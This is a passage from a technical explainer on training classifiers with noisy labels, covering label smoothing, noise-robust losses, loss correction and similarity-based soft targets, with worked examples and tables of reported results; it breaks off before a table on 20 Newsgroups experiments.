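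The last two rows show a drawback of soft targets. The model gives a correctly labelled husky photo a husky probability of 0.90, which is above the target of 0.80, so training on even the correct label lowers the husky logit. The even target mostly raises the truck logit, while the similarity-based target raises only the logit for wolf, the class that annotators are most likely to confuse with husky.

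Soft targets seem to do little harm to accuracy on clean data, at least when they spread probability evenly across the classes. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton compared networks trained without smoothing and with α = 0.1. With smoothing, accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

A variant called label relaxation avoids pushing correct predictions down. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimistic because it allows any target within a set distance of the one-hot target and uses the one that best fits the prediction. Training then does not push the correctly labelled husky's prediction of 0.90 towards wolf.

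### Where the pull stops

A one-hot target has no finite best logits, but a soft target does. The prediction matches the target when the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities. For label smoothing, the best lead of the recorded class over any other is

ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)] = ln[1 + K(1 − α)/α]

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target gap between the labelled class's logit and each of the others is ln 91, or about 4.5. If the gap grows beyond that, the gradient changes sign and narrows it. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses a slightly different version of label smoothing that divides α among only the other K − 1 classes. The gap is then ln[(K − 1)(1 − α)/α], or about 4.4 for ten classes and 9.1 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

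A soft target limits how far a single wrong label can move a prediction. In the example, the husky logit starts 2.4 above the wolf logit, and the network has to reverse that lead to fit the wrong label exactly. The even target requires a wolf lead of ln 8 = 2.1, a total shift of 4.5. The similarity-based target requires a wolf lead of 1.5, a total shift of 3.9. A one-hot target sets no limit on the shift, because no finite lead fits it exactly.

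An even target also requires all the other logits to be equal, so for a husky, wolf and truck should end up equally far behind. Müller and colleagues saw this in the features that feed the final layer. In a network trained with one-hot targets, photos of two poodle breeds varied continuously in how close they were to tench, a fish. Smoothing removed almost all of this variation. A similarity-based target instead keeps wolf's logit above truck's, by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in the husky row.

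### The wrong label is still on top

In every row of the table, the recorded label has the highest probability. Lu and colleagues give the example of a dog labelled "cat". Smoothing makes the target less misleading, but "cat" remains the top class for any α below 1. A network that fits its soft targets perfectly therefore predicts the wrong class for every mislabelled training photo, just as it would with one-hot targets.

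Soft targets also don't help when the network averages the targets. In the earlier example of 100 near-identical husky photos, 80 were labelled "husky" and 20 "wolf". One-hot targets lead to a prediction of 0.80 for husky and 0.20 for wolf. The even targets average to 0.66 and 0.24, and the similarity-based ones to 0.68 and 0.30. Husky gets the higher probability in all three cases, but its lead is smaller with soft targets. Smoothing evenly across classes can never change which class has the highest average, because it scales all the label frequencies by 1 − α and adds the same constant to each.

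Hanselle and colleagues prove something similar for a linear classifier trained on two classes with squared error. Smoothing multiplies all the classifier's weights by 1 − α, which changes its confidence but leaves every example on the same side of the boundary.

Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the stage between averaging and perfect memorisation. Suppose the network has reached the average prediction for the 100 photos and can now memorise one wrong "wolf" label. Doing so lowers that photo's loss by 1.61 with a one-hot target, by 0.77 with the even target and by 0.54 with the similarity-based one. Because the soft targets cut the gain from memorising the error to about half or a third, other examples are more likely to keep the prediction at husky. The same reduction applies to unusual photos with correct labels, which the network may need to memorise.

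Lu and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by taking smoothing to an extreme. With symmetric noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best α was 0.8 or 0.9. At α = 0.9 with ten classes, the recorded label gets 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, so the network has very little to fit. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the weights stayed closer to their starting values as α increased, which limits how much the network can memorise individual photos.

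In the same experiments, training with a negative α, which makes the target more extreme than one-hot, also beat ordinary training for most of the values tested, so softening the targets is not the only remedy.

### Losses that discount contradicted labels

Replacing cross-entropy with a loss such as mean absolute error can also limit a wrong label's influence, even if the target stays one-hot. If the model gives the recorded class probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot target. This sum equals 2 − 2p, so it never exceeds 2.

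For any loss that depends only on p, the probability the network gives the recorded class, the chain rule makes the gradient on the logits equal to the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p times the steepness of the loss at p. Cross-entropy has a steepness of 1/p, so its multiplier is 1. Half the mean absolute error, 1 − p, has a steepness of 1 everywhere, so its multiplier is p. With this second loss, a label given a probability of 0.08 has only 8% of the pull it would have under cross-entropy.

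Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss between the two:

L = (1 − p^r)/r, with r between 0 and 1

The multiplier is p^r, where r is the exponent the paper calls q, since q here stands for the target. As r approaches 0 the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at r = 1 it is 1 − p. The truncated version is constant when p is at or below a threshold, set at 0.5 in the paper, so those labels have no effect on training. Because an untrained network gives nearly every label a probability below 0.5, the paper advises keeping every example at first, then alternating between training and choosing which examples to keep.

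*ε-Softmax* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a number m to the network's highest probability and divides all the probabilities by m + 1, which makes the prediction almost one-hot, then applies cross-entropy. The gradient is unchanged when the top class differs from the label, but when they match it shrinks to p/(p + m) of its ordinary size, where p is the highest probability before m is added.

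For the husky photo, these losses give the following gradients on the husky logit:

| Loss | Labelled "wolf" (wrong) | Labelled "husky" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, r = 0.7 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Truncated version, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Half the mean absolute error | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Cross-entropy with ε-softmax, m = 10,000 | 0.90 | almost 0 |

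One wrong label cancels nine correct ones under cross-entropy, fewer than two under generalised cross-entropy, and less than one under mean absolute error. No soft target in the earlier table limits a wrong label nearly as much as the last two losses do. ε-softmax by itself differs from the other methods because a contradicted label keeps its full pull until the network predicts it, and then the pull almost vanishes. Wang and colleagues compare this to early stopping. They combine ε-softmax with mean absolute error, and in one CIFAR-10 experiment they weighted the two parts 0.01 and 5 respectively. With those weights, mean absolute error supplies nearly all of the gradient for the mislabelled husky.

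Mean absolute error also has a theoretical guarantee against symmetric label noise. Its loss summed over all K possible labels is 2K − 2, whatever the network predicts. With noise rate η, the expected loss is therefore the clean loss multiplied by 1 − η − η/(K − 1), plus a constant. The multiplier is positive as long as η is below 1 − 1/K, so the same classifier minimises both the noisy and the clean loss. On the 100 husky photos, the total loss is lowest when the network gives husky a probability of 1, which amounts to a majority vote. The near-one-hot predictions of ε-softmax make the sum over labels nearly constant for other losses too.

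But the guarantee applies to the average over unlimited data. A network that memorises every wrong label also reaches a mean absolute error of zero on its training set, and the weak gradients only slow this down.

### The price of ignoring contradictions

A wrong label affects the loss in the same way as a correct label that the network has yet to learn. At the start of training on 100 classes, the network gives each class a probability of about 1%. Under mean absolute error, every label, correct or wrong, then pulls about 1% as strongly as it would under cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with mean absolute error on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, and its best accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.9% after seven epochs. *ε-Softmax* reports an accuracy of 5.3% on clean CIFAR-100 for mean absolute error alone.

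Later work tries to keep the protection without this underfitting. In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that compromises such as generalised cross-entropy still put too much weight on labels with a very low probability p, because the loss gets infinitely steep as p approaches zero. At p = 0.001 and r = 0.7, a label has about eight times as much pull under generalised cross-entropy as it has when the loss is half the mean absolute error. They define a loss's variation ratio as its greatest steepness divided by its smallest, which is 1 for mean absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy.

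They prove that a loss tolerates noise if this ratio is at most the probability of the correct label divided by that of the most common wrong one. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the limit is 13.5. With 40% pair noise, where errors are between two classes, it is only 1.5, so the loss must be almost as flat as mean absolute error. Their variant of cross-entropy, −ln(p + a), has a ratio of (1 + a)/a, which meets the first limit at a = 0.08 and the second at a = 2. Too low a ratio may weaken the fit again, and they recommend a moderate one.

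Hu and Ma (2026) compare several of these losses on CIFAR-100 in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. One part of their own loss, BEF, compares the recorded class with all the other classes together, and another part compares it with each of them in turn. Normalised cross-entropy divides the loss for the recorded label by the sum of the losses for all labels. In the last column, a fixed transition matrix determines the wrong labels.

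| Loss | Clean labels | Symmetric, 40% | Symmetric, 80% | Class-dependent, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4% | 40.0% | 7.8% | 41.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6% | 57.5% | 20.8% | 41.9% |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 29.5% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 20.5% |
| ε-softmax with mean absolute error | 70.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 51.0% |
| BEF | 71.9% | 64.6% | 32.8% | 59.2% |

The best combinations now lose little or nothing on clean labels and gain more than 20 points under heavy symmetric noise. Differences of a few points mean less because they depend on tuning. *ε-Softmax* reports 70.6% for generalised cross-entropy on clean labels, six points higher than here. The best value of m can also depend on the kind of noise. For ε-softmax with mean absolute error, m = 10,000 gave 59.2% under 40% symmetric noise but 40.4% under class-dependent noise, where m = 100 gave 48.5%. Hu and Ma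 also found that generalised cross-entropy still overfits wrong labels late in training in several settings. They did not include label smoothing in the comparison.

Generalised cross-entropy gains 17 points over cross-entropy under 40% symmetric noise, but nothing under class-dependent noise at the same rate. A likely reason is that it discounts only labels to which the network assigns a low probability. Suppose a husky looks so much like a wolf that the network predicts 0.55 for husky and 0.43 for wolf. If the image is labelled "wolf", cross-entropy lowers the husky logit with a strength of 0.55, generalised cross-entropy with r = 0.7 lowers it with a strength of 0.30, and the similarity-based target with 0.37. For the clear husky, predicted at 0.90, the strength was 0.15 with generalised cross-entropy and 0.72 with the similarity-based target. Generalised cross-entropy therefore has almost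 no advantage over the similarity-based target when the two classes look alike.

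## If label smoothing is equivalent to adding label noise, why can it help?

Label smoothing usually raises test accuracy by a few percentage points when labels are noisy, even though, on average, it changes the training targets exactly as extra symmetric noise would. This is most likely because smoothing penalises large differences between logits, so memorising a wrong label lowers the training loss by less. Theorists have proved versions of this only for linear classifiers and simplified network models, and no theory yet predicts which smoothing rate gives the best accuracy.

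### Equal on average

*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) describes two competing intuitions. Smoothing might help because it keeps the network from becoming too confident about any one label, or it might hurt because it is equivalent to adding label noise.

Suppose each recorded label is replaced, with probability α, by a class drawn uniformly at random from all K. The one-hot target then averages (1 − α) y_k + α/K, which is the smoothed target. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss on the noisy labels equals the loss on the smoothed target. On average, one replacement in K restores the recorded label, so smoothing at rate α corresponds to a noise rate of α(K − 1)/K, or 9% with α = 0.1 and ten classes.

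With two classes, it is easy to see how smoothing and existing noise combine. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong and that the soft target moves a probability s from the recorded class to the other one, so that s = α/2. A correct label then gives the true class 1 − s, and a wrong label gives it s. The average targets are

true class: (1 − e)(1 − s) + es

other class: e(1 − s) + (1 − e)s

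and the difference between them, the margin, is

(1 − 2e)(1 − 2s)

With 20% of the labels wrong and s = 0.05, the margin is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, the same as for one-hot targets with 23% of the labels wrong. The true class keeps a positive margin as long as e and s are both below one half, but smoothing always reduces that margin.

Label smoothing and label noise have different effects on a finite dataset. If a dataset contains 11 near-identical examples of one class, each with a 20% chance of having the wrong label, there is a 1.2% chance that the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones. Smoothing doesn't change that chance, but flipping another 5% of the labels at random would raise it to 2.3% and give the network more wrong labels to memorise. Smoothing reduces the average margin between the correct and wrong labels, as noise does, but it adds no random variation.

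A training program could also redraw the flips at every step, so that no wrong label lasts. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, note that this matches smoothing on average but can train the network differently. They prove that such flips help a two-layer network learn two classes when the original labels are correct. Each input in their model contains a pattern that indicates the class and a much stronger random part that does not. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training labels by memorising the random parts, and its test error stays at 24% or more. With a small share of labels flipped at each step, the training loss never approaches zero, but the test error becomes very small if the inputs have enough dimensions.

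Once the network has memorised an example, the correct label produces almost no gradient, while a flipped label produces a nearly full-strength one, so occasional flips during training undo the memorisation. The network still learns the class pattern, because all the examples share it and the effects of the flips on it mostly cancel. For a single example, the gradients from correct and flipped labels balance on average when the predicted probability of the correct label is 1 minus the flip rate, and the gradient from label smoothing is zero at the same point. Smoothing may therefore limit memorisation to a similar level, though the proof does not cover smoothing. Ordinary label errors don't have this benefit, because they stay the same throughout training and the network can memorise them.

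### Loss correction does the opposite

Loss correction tries to undo the noise. It needs the transition matrix T. Patrini and colleagues proposed a backward and a forward version.

Write ℓ_k for the loss that a prediction would have if the label were k. Backward correction replaces the loss for the recorded label j with a weighted sum of the losses for all labels:

backward loss for label j = Σ_k (T⁻¹)_jk ℓ_k

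The inverse matrix cancels the noise on average. An example of class i gets label j with probability T_ij, so its expected corrected loss is Σ_j T_ij Σ_k (T⁻¹)_jk ℓ_k = ℓ_i, the loss for the true class. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased.

Forward correction leaves the label alone and applies the noise to the prediction:

forward loss for label j = −ln Σ_i p_i T_ij

The sum is the probability that the example would get label j if the network's predictions were right. The network can then give "husky" a probability of 1 for a photo while the sum for "wolf" stays above zero, because huskies are occasionally labelled as wolves.

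With a symmetric noise matrix for husky, wolf and truck that has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, backward correction gives a photo labelled "wolf" the loss 1.29 ℓ_wolf − 0.14 ℓ_husky − 0.14 ℓ_truck. This is equivalent to using the target (−0.14, 1.29, −0.14), which is more extreme than one-hot. If 80 of 100 husky photos are labelled correctly and the other 20 are split evenly between "wolf" and "truck", the corrected targets average exactly (1, 0, 0). Smoothing at the rate that corresponds to this noise, α = 0.3, gives an average of (0.66, 0.17, 0.17).

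The contrast holds for any number of classes. Let A be the average of the losses for all K labels, and let y be the recorded label. For symmetric noise that corresponds to a smoothing rate of α, the two losses are

label smoothing: (1 − α) ℓ_y + αA

backward correction: (ℓ_y − αA) / (1 − α)

Smoothing adds the average loss where backward correction subtracts it. For the husky photo with predictions of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the methods give these gradients on the husky logit, where a positive value lowers the logit:

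| Training loss | Labelled "wolf" (wrong) | Labelled "husky" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward correction | 1.04 | −0.39 |
| Forward correction | 0.32 | −0.09 |

Backward correction slightly strengthens the pull of a wrong label, but it makes the pull of a correct label almost four times as strong. One wrong label then cancels fewer than three correct ones, compared with nine under one-hot training. Forward correction mainly weakens the pull of the wrong label.

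Forward correction and smoothing are more closely related than these gradients suggest. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, point out that smoothing averages the logarithms of the probabilities, while forward correction takes the logarithm of their average. If both use the same averaging weights, the forward loss is therefore never larger than the smoothed loss. The difference is greatest when a confident prediction contradicts the label. If the network is nearly certain of husky and the label is "wolf", the forward loss cannot exceed −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, but the smoothed loss has no upper limit.

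### The results at 20% noise

If removing the bias were what mattered, backward correction would do better than one-hot training and smoothing would do worse. Lukasik and colleagues tested this by adding 20% symmetric noise to the training labels of three datasets. On the two CIFAR datasets, they trained networks of 32 and 56 layers, five times per setting. The table shows test accuracy for all three methods, with α = 0.1.

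| Dataset and network | One-hot | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 57.06% | 60.70% | 61.29% | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 54.93% | 59.04% | 60.00% | 52.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.44% | 83.95% | 80.78% | 77.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 77.98% | 80.98% | 79.66% | 77.32% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 70.86% | 71.12% | 73.04% | – |

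Smoothing raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR, which is many times the variation between runs. Backward correction lowered accuracy in all four cases, though at α = 0.1 it corrected for only about half of the noise.

The best value of α is harder to reconcile with the theory. For loss correction, α should match the noise level, which is about 0.2, but with the 32-layer network on CIFAR, all three methods did better when α was far higher. At such values, backward correction overtook one-hot training, and forward correction gave the best accuracy overall. On ImageNet, smoothing peaked at 71.55% with α = 0.2 and fell below one-hot training at α = 0.6. Forward correction peaked at 73.35% with α = 0.4, a gain of 2.5 points over one-hot training, compared with 0.7 for smoothing. If loss correction worked only by removing bias, overcorrecting should not help, so loss correction probably also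 limits memorisation.

Backward correction can also fail because of memorisation. Liu points out that the proof of unbiasedness assumes the prediction is independent of the particular wrong label an example received, which is false for a network that memorises labels. The corrected loss also encourages memorisation more than the uncorrected loss does, because its target for the recorded class is above 1, which no prediction can reach. The network can therefore lower the loss without limit by becoming more certain of each recorded label, right or wrong.

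Lukasik and colleagues also checked what the 32-layer network predicted for its own CIFAR-100 training images. The last column below is the remainder after the two columns before it.

| α | Correctly labelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: true class | Mislabelled images: wrong label | Mislabelled images: any other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.75% | 39.92% | 17.88% | 42.20% |
| 0.1 | 87.99% | 48.58% | 12.27% | 39.15% |
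| 0.2 | 88.27% | 53.01% | 8.32% | 38.67% |

At α = 0.2, the network reproduced fewer than half as many wrong labels as with one-hot targets, and the share of mislabelled images it assigned to their true class rose by 13 percentage points. About 3.5 of those points came from images that the one-hot network had assigned to a class that was neither the true class nor the wrong label, so smoothing also corrected errors that were not copied labels. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images rose slightly too.

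Even without smoothing, this network had memorised only 18% of the wrong labels, far fewer than the pretrained networks of Li, Fan and colleagues. The experiment therefore falls between averaging and full memorisation, where smoothing can help most. It provides little evidence about larger networks or longer training.

### Smoothing as a penalty on large logits

Lukasik and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation, meaning a penalty that favours simpler classifiers. A result in Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, makes the penalty easy to see. They prove that any loss splits, in only one way up to constants, into a part that sums to a constant over all labels and a part that does not depend on the label. For cross-entropy the split is

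ℓ_y = U_y + A

U_y = −z_y + (1/K) Σ_k z_k

A = ln Σ_k exp(z_k) − (1/K) Σ_k z_k

The label term U_y falls as the logit of the recorded class rises above the average logit. A is the average loss from before, now written in terms of logits. It is smallest when all the logits are equal and grows as they move apart. Substituting the split into the earlier formulas gives

one-hot training: U_y + A

label smoothing: (1 − α) U_y + A

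backward correction: U_y / (1 − α) + A

Symmetric noise and smoothing each multiply the expected label term by a factor below 1, so they are equivalent on average. Weakening the label term increases the relative weight of the penalty A. Smoothing increases it by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.1 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.9. Memorising a single label therefore lowers the smoothed loss by less than the unsmoothed loss.

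Lukasik and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the penalty is smallest when all weights are zero, because every class then has the same logit for every input. Smoothing therefore pulls the weights towards zero, much as weight decay does. Hanselle and colleagues showed that shrinking the weights alone need not change any prediction, so Lukasik and colleagues use an example in which the boundary between the classes moves.

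Their data form two round clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 5% of the examples in the negative cluster have positive labels. The best boundary runs midway between the clusters. Logistic regression on the noisy labels puts the boundary closer to the negative cluster, and smoothing moves it back as α increases. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights has a similar effect.

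A rough calculation, which treats each cluster as a single point and assumes the logit changes linearly between them, shows why the boundary moves. In the negative cluster, 5% of the labels are positive, so the best logit there is −ln 19 ≈ −2.9. In the positive cluster every label is positive, so one-hot targets push the logit up without limit, and the boundary, where the logit is zero, moves towards the negative cluster. Smoothing keeps the positive cluster's logit finite and makes the two logits more nearly equal in size. The boundary then lies 35% of the way from the negative to the positive cluster at α = 0.01, 43% at α = 0.1 and 47% at α = 0.5.

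The example is less relevant to the CIFAR results than it seems. Its label noise is one-sided, whereas the networks were trained with symmetric label noise. Its clusters are also compact, with each centre about 14 standard deviations from the midline, so the boundary could move a long way without misclassifying any points.

For deep networks, Lukasik and colleagues offer the linear result only as a first step, and they leave open whether there is a formal link between smoothing and shrinkage. A penalty on logits does not necessarily simplify the classifier, because a deep network can change its features as well as its final weights. The best evidence that it does is indirect and comes from Lu and colleagues, who saw smaller weight changes with stronger smoothing.

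Strong smoothing may also help because it keeps the logits close together. With ten classes, the smoothed loss is lowest when the recorded class's logit exceeds the others by 4.5 at α = 0.1, but by only 0.75 at α = 0.9. When the logits are nearly equal, A is almost flat and cross-entropy behaves almost like U_y alone, an observation that Lemire Paquin and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Shoham and colleagues. U_y sums to zero over all labels, so it has the same guarantee against symmetric noise as mean absolute error. This might explain why Lu and colleagues got their best results with such high smoothing rates.

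A method for adapting pretrained image models is consistent with this idea. In *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the softmax function twice before computing the cross-entropy. The second softmax receives probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so its inputs never differ by more than 1. As the noise increased, ordinary tuning made the model less accurate than it was before tuning, while the double softmax remained robust. However, the double softmax also nearly removes the gradient when a confident prediction contradicts the label, which could protect the model by itself, so this is not a clean test.

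### Theories based on memorisation

The penalty shows how smoothing discourages memorisation but not how much accuracy that should gain. Chen and colleagues start from the opposite extreme, a network that fits every smoothed target exactly, including those of the mislabelled examples. Let c be the probability that the target gives the recorded class and a the share of correct labels. With symmetric noise and M classes, the loss on clean test data is then

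−a ln c − (1 − a) ln[(1 − c)/(M − 1)]

The test loss is smallest when c = a, whatever the number of classes. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the target should give the recorded class a probability of 0.8. With two classes, the test loss is 0.50 at c = 0.8 and 0.93 at c = 0.99, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. The measured losses of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed this formula closely.

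But the formula covers only the loss. Measured accuracy also changed, although smoothing should not affect the accuracy of a network that fits all its targets. On MNIST, accuracy was best at stronger smoothing than the loss was, and Chen and colleagues call the discrepancy an open problem. Weak smoothing, with c at 0.90 or 0.95, helped only when at least about 90% of the labels were correct. With more noise, it lowered accuracy by up to 8%, while much stronger smoothing raised it. Lukasik and colleagues saw no such drop on CIFAR at α = 0.1, so the safe range of smoothing probably depends on the dataset and the network.

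Results with early stopping also support the regularisation account. When Chen and colleagues measured accuracy at the best point for early stopping, the best smoothing rate no longer followed any clear pattern. They suggest that smoothing may be unnecessary when training is stopped early.

Liu's analysis of rare and common kinds of example also gives conditions under which smoothing beats loss correction. It covers two classes, and the network again draws its prediction at random, now from the average target for each kind of example. Suppose that a kind of example appears three times and the noise rate is 20%. The error rates for that kind are then as follows:

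| Wrong labels among the three | One-hot | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 35% | 22% |
| Two | 67% | 65% | 78% |

Loss correction makes the majority label more probable, which helps when that label is right and hurts when it is wrong. Smoothing makes the majority label less probable, so it does better than loss correction exactly when most of an example's labels are wrong. Such examples are usually of rare kinds. When an example has three labels, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 10%.

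The result does not explain why smoothing beats one-hot training. In this model, smoothing raises the average error over all examples from 20% to 23%, as the equivalence with noise implies. An ordinary classifier also reports its top class instead of drawing one at random, and all three methods in the table give the same top class.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, link memorising wrong labels to lower test accuracy through the network's features. Late in training, the features of each class usually converge towards a single point, far from the points for other classes. To memorise a husky labelled "wolf", the network has to move that image's features away from those of the other huskies. They argue that this makes the network map similar inputs less consistently, so the features of new huskies spread out as well. They call this spread, relative to the distance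 between the classes, dilation. As dilation increases, more test examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

To measure the relation, they trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with label noise of 2.5% to 40%. They measured memorisation by how far the features of mislabelled training examples lay from those of test examples of their true class. A standard measure of spread rose roughly linearly with memorisation, along the same line for one-hot and smoothed targets. For the same amount of noise, networks trained with smoothing memorised less, so their spread was smaller.

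The theoretical model assumes this straight line. It fixes the centres of two classes and lets the network move mislabelled examples towards their recorded class, with dilation increasing in proportion to the movement. Smoothing brings the best positions of the two classes closer together, so there is less benefit in moving an example from one to the other. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in this model, dilation at the optimum is smaller with smoothing than with one-hot targets.

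The proof holds only if the noise is low and the smoothing is strong enough compared with weight decay. It also assumes that the network memorises only wrong labels, and not unusual examples with correct labels. The researchers observed the straight line in experiments, and found a different one for squared error. So the theorem explains why smoothing reduces memorisation if memorisation has this effect, but not why it should have this effect in a deep network.

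### Evidence from other experiments

The same researchers compared the two kinds of target in larger networks, one with 18 layers and one with 13. They trained both on four image datasets, with 0% to 30% of the labels replaced at random, and tuned the smoothing rate on data without added noise. Smoothing had the higher average accuracy in all 24 comparisons with added noise, but in only five of the eight without it. The table shows the results for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

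| Labels replaced | One-hot | Smoothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | +0.4 |
| 10% | 70.9% | 71.8% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +2.3 |
| 30% | 52.5% | 55.3% | +2.8 |

Each average comes from only three runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The 13-layer network gained less than 1 point on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. The largest difference, 21 points on a dataset of house numbers, arose because one-hot accuracy varied greatly from run to run. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single gain, and it suggests a real but modest benefit.

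Results on text with naturally occurring label errors are harder to interpret. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict whether a sentence is too complex for Vikidia, an encyclopaedia for children. The training sentences came from paired Wikipedia and Vikidia articles. Every Wikipedia sentence was labelled "complex" and every Vikidia sentence "simple", so plain sentences from Wikipedia were mislabelled. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which measure the chance that the classifier ranks a random complex sentence above a random simple one. Guessing would score 0.5.

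| Training language | Test language | Ordinary training | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.521 | 0.812 |
| English | Average of five others | 0.521 | 0.780 |
| French | French | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| French | Average of five others | 0.802 | 0.795 |

The large jump in English can't be credited to smoothing alone, because Khallaf and Sharoff combined it with a filter that removed sentences flagged as noisy, 20% of the English training data and 25% of the French. With another filter, which removed less than 1% of the English sentences, the model scored 0.921 without smoothing, compared with 0.521 in the ordinary run. Removing so little data is unlikely to make that much difference, so the ordinary English run probably failed to train properly and is a poor baseline. Against the sounder French baseline, the combined treatment gained 0.02 in French and lost slightly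 in the other languages.

Much of the noise in this dataset also came from defects in the text rather than wrong labels. The researchers inspected 230 English sentences that three other methods had all flagged and found wrong labels in 46. Sentence fragments, leftover formatting and similar defects were far more common. A smoothing rate of 0.1 worked best and rates of 0.15 or more made predictions worse, whereas the CIFAR networks did best at rates far above the noise rate. The very high rates that suit symmetric noise on small images may therefore be a poor choice for fine-tuning a language model on two classes.

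## Is it better to favour similar classes than to spread probability evenly?

In experiments with noisy labels, targets that favour similar classes have scored between 0.5 and 9.5 percentage points higher than targets that spread probability evenly. But the two kinds of target probably also differed in how much probability they took off the recorded label, so the gain may have little to do with similarity. One experiment, which used clean labels, changed only which classes received that probability. Favouring randomly chosen classes often gave fewer errors than favouring the classes that were actually similar.

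### Three ways to find the similar classes

Many datasets come with a class hierarchy, a tree that might group husky and wolf under "animal" and put truck under "vehicle". Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, turn such a tree into soft targets. The distance d between two classes is the height of the smallest group that contains both, divided by the height of the tree. If the recorded class is y, class k gets

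q_k = exp(−β d(k, y)) / Σ_j exp(−β d(j, y))

A very large β gives a one-hot target, and β = 0 gives every class the same share. In the small tree above, husky and wolf are 0.5 apart and truck is at distance 1 from both. With β = 3, the target for a photo labelled "husky" is 0.786 for husky, 0.175 for wolf and 0.039 for truck. A photo labelled "truck" keeps 0.909 for truck, because no other class is close to it. The same β therefore moves more probability away from some labels than from others.

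The network can also learn during training which classes are similar. In online label smoothing, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, the target for "cat" comes partly from the network's own predictions. After each epoch, the method averages the predictions for the images labelled "cat" that the network also classified as cats. It combines this average with the one-hot target for use in the next epoch. If the network tends to give cat photos a small probability of being dogs, the new target for "cat" also includes a small probability for "dog".

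Guo, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Label Confusion Learning to Enhance Text Classification Models*, compute a separate target for each text. Their Label Confusion Model runs alongside an ordinary text classifier during training:

1. The classifier turns the text into a vector and predicts class probabilities p from it.
2. A second small network produces a vector for each class, starting from random values.
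3. The model takes the dot product of the text's vector with each class vector. Another layer and a softmax turn these similarity scores into probabilities c, one for each class.
4. The model multiplies the one-hot target y by a constant λ (α in the paper), adds c, and applies a softmax again: q = softmax(λy + c).
5. Training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k), which is the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the target.

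Training also adjusts the class vectors, so it can reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction, as well as the reverse. After training on 20 Newsgroups, topics from the same group had similar vectors. Users discard the extra parts after training, so they don't slow down prediction.

The remaining approach uses similar examples instead of similar classes. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, compare images by their features in CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. For each training image, they find the 100 nearest images and calculate each label's share among them. The target gives these shares a weight of 0.7 and the recorded label a weight of 0.3. Suppose a husky is labelled "wolf" and its neighbours have 80 "husky" labels and 20 "wolf" labels. Its target is then 0.56 for husky and 0.44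 for wolf, so the true class gets the most weight, which a fixed table of targets could not achieve.

### The 20 Newsgroups experiments

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text between learned similarity and even smoothing. They mislabelled 6%, 12% or 30% of the messages in 20 Newsgroups, always choosing the wrong label from the same topic group. A message about hockey might be labelled "baseball", but not "cryptography". They used two classifiers, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and a very small version of BERT. They set the constant λ to 4 and the baseline's smoothing rate to 0.1. The table gives test accuracy.

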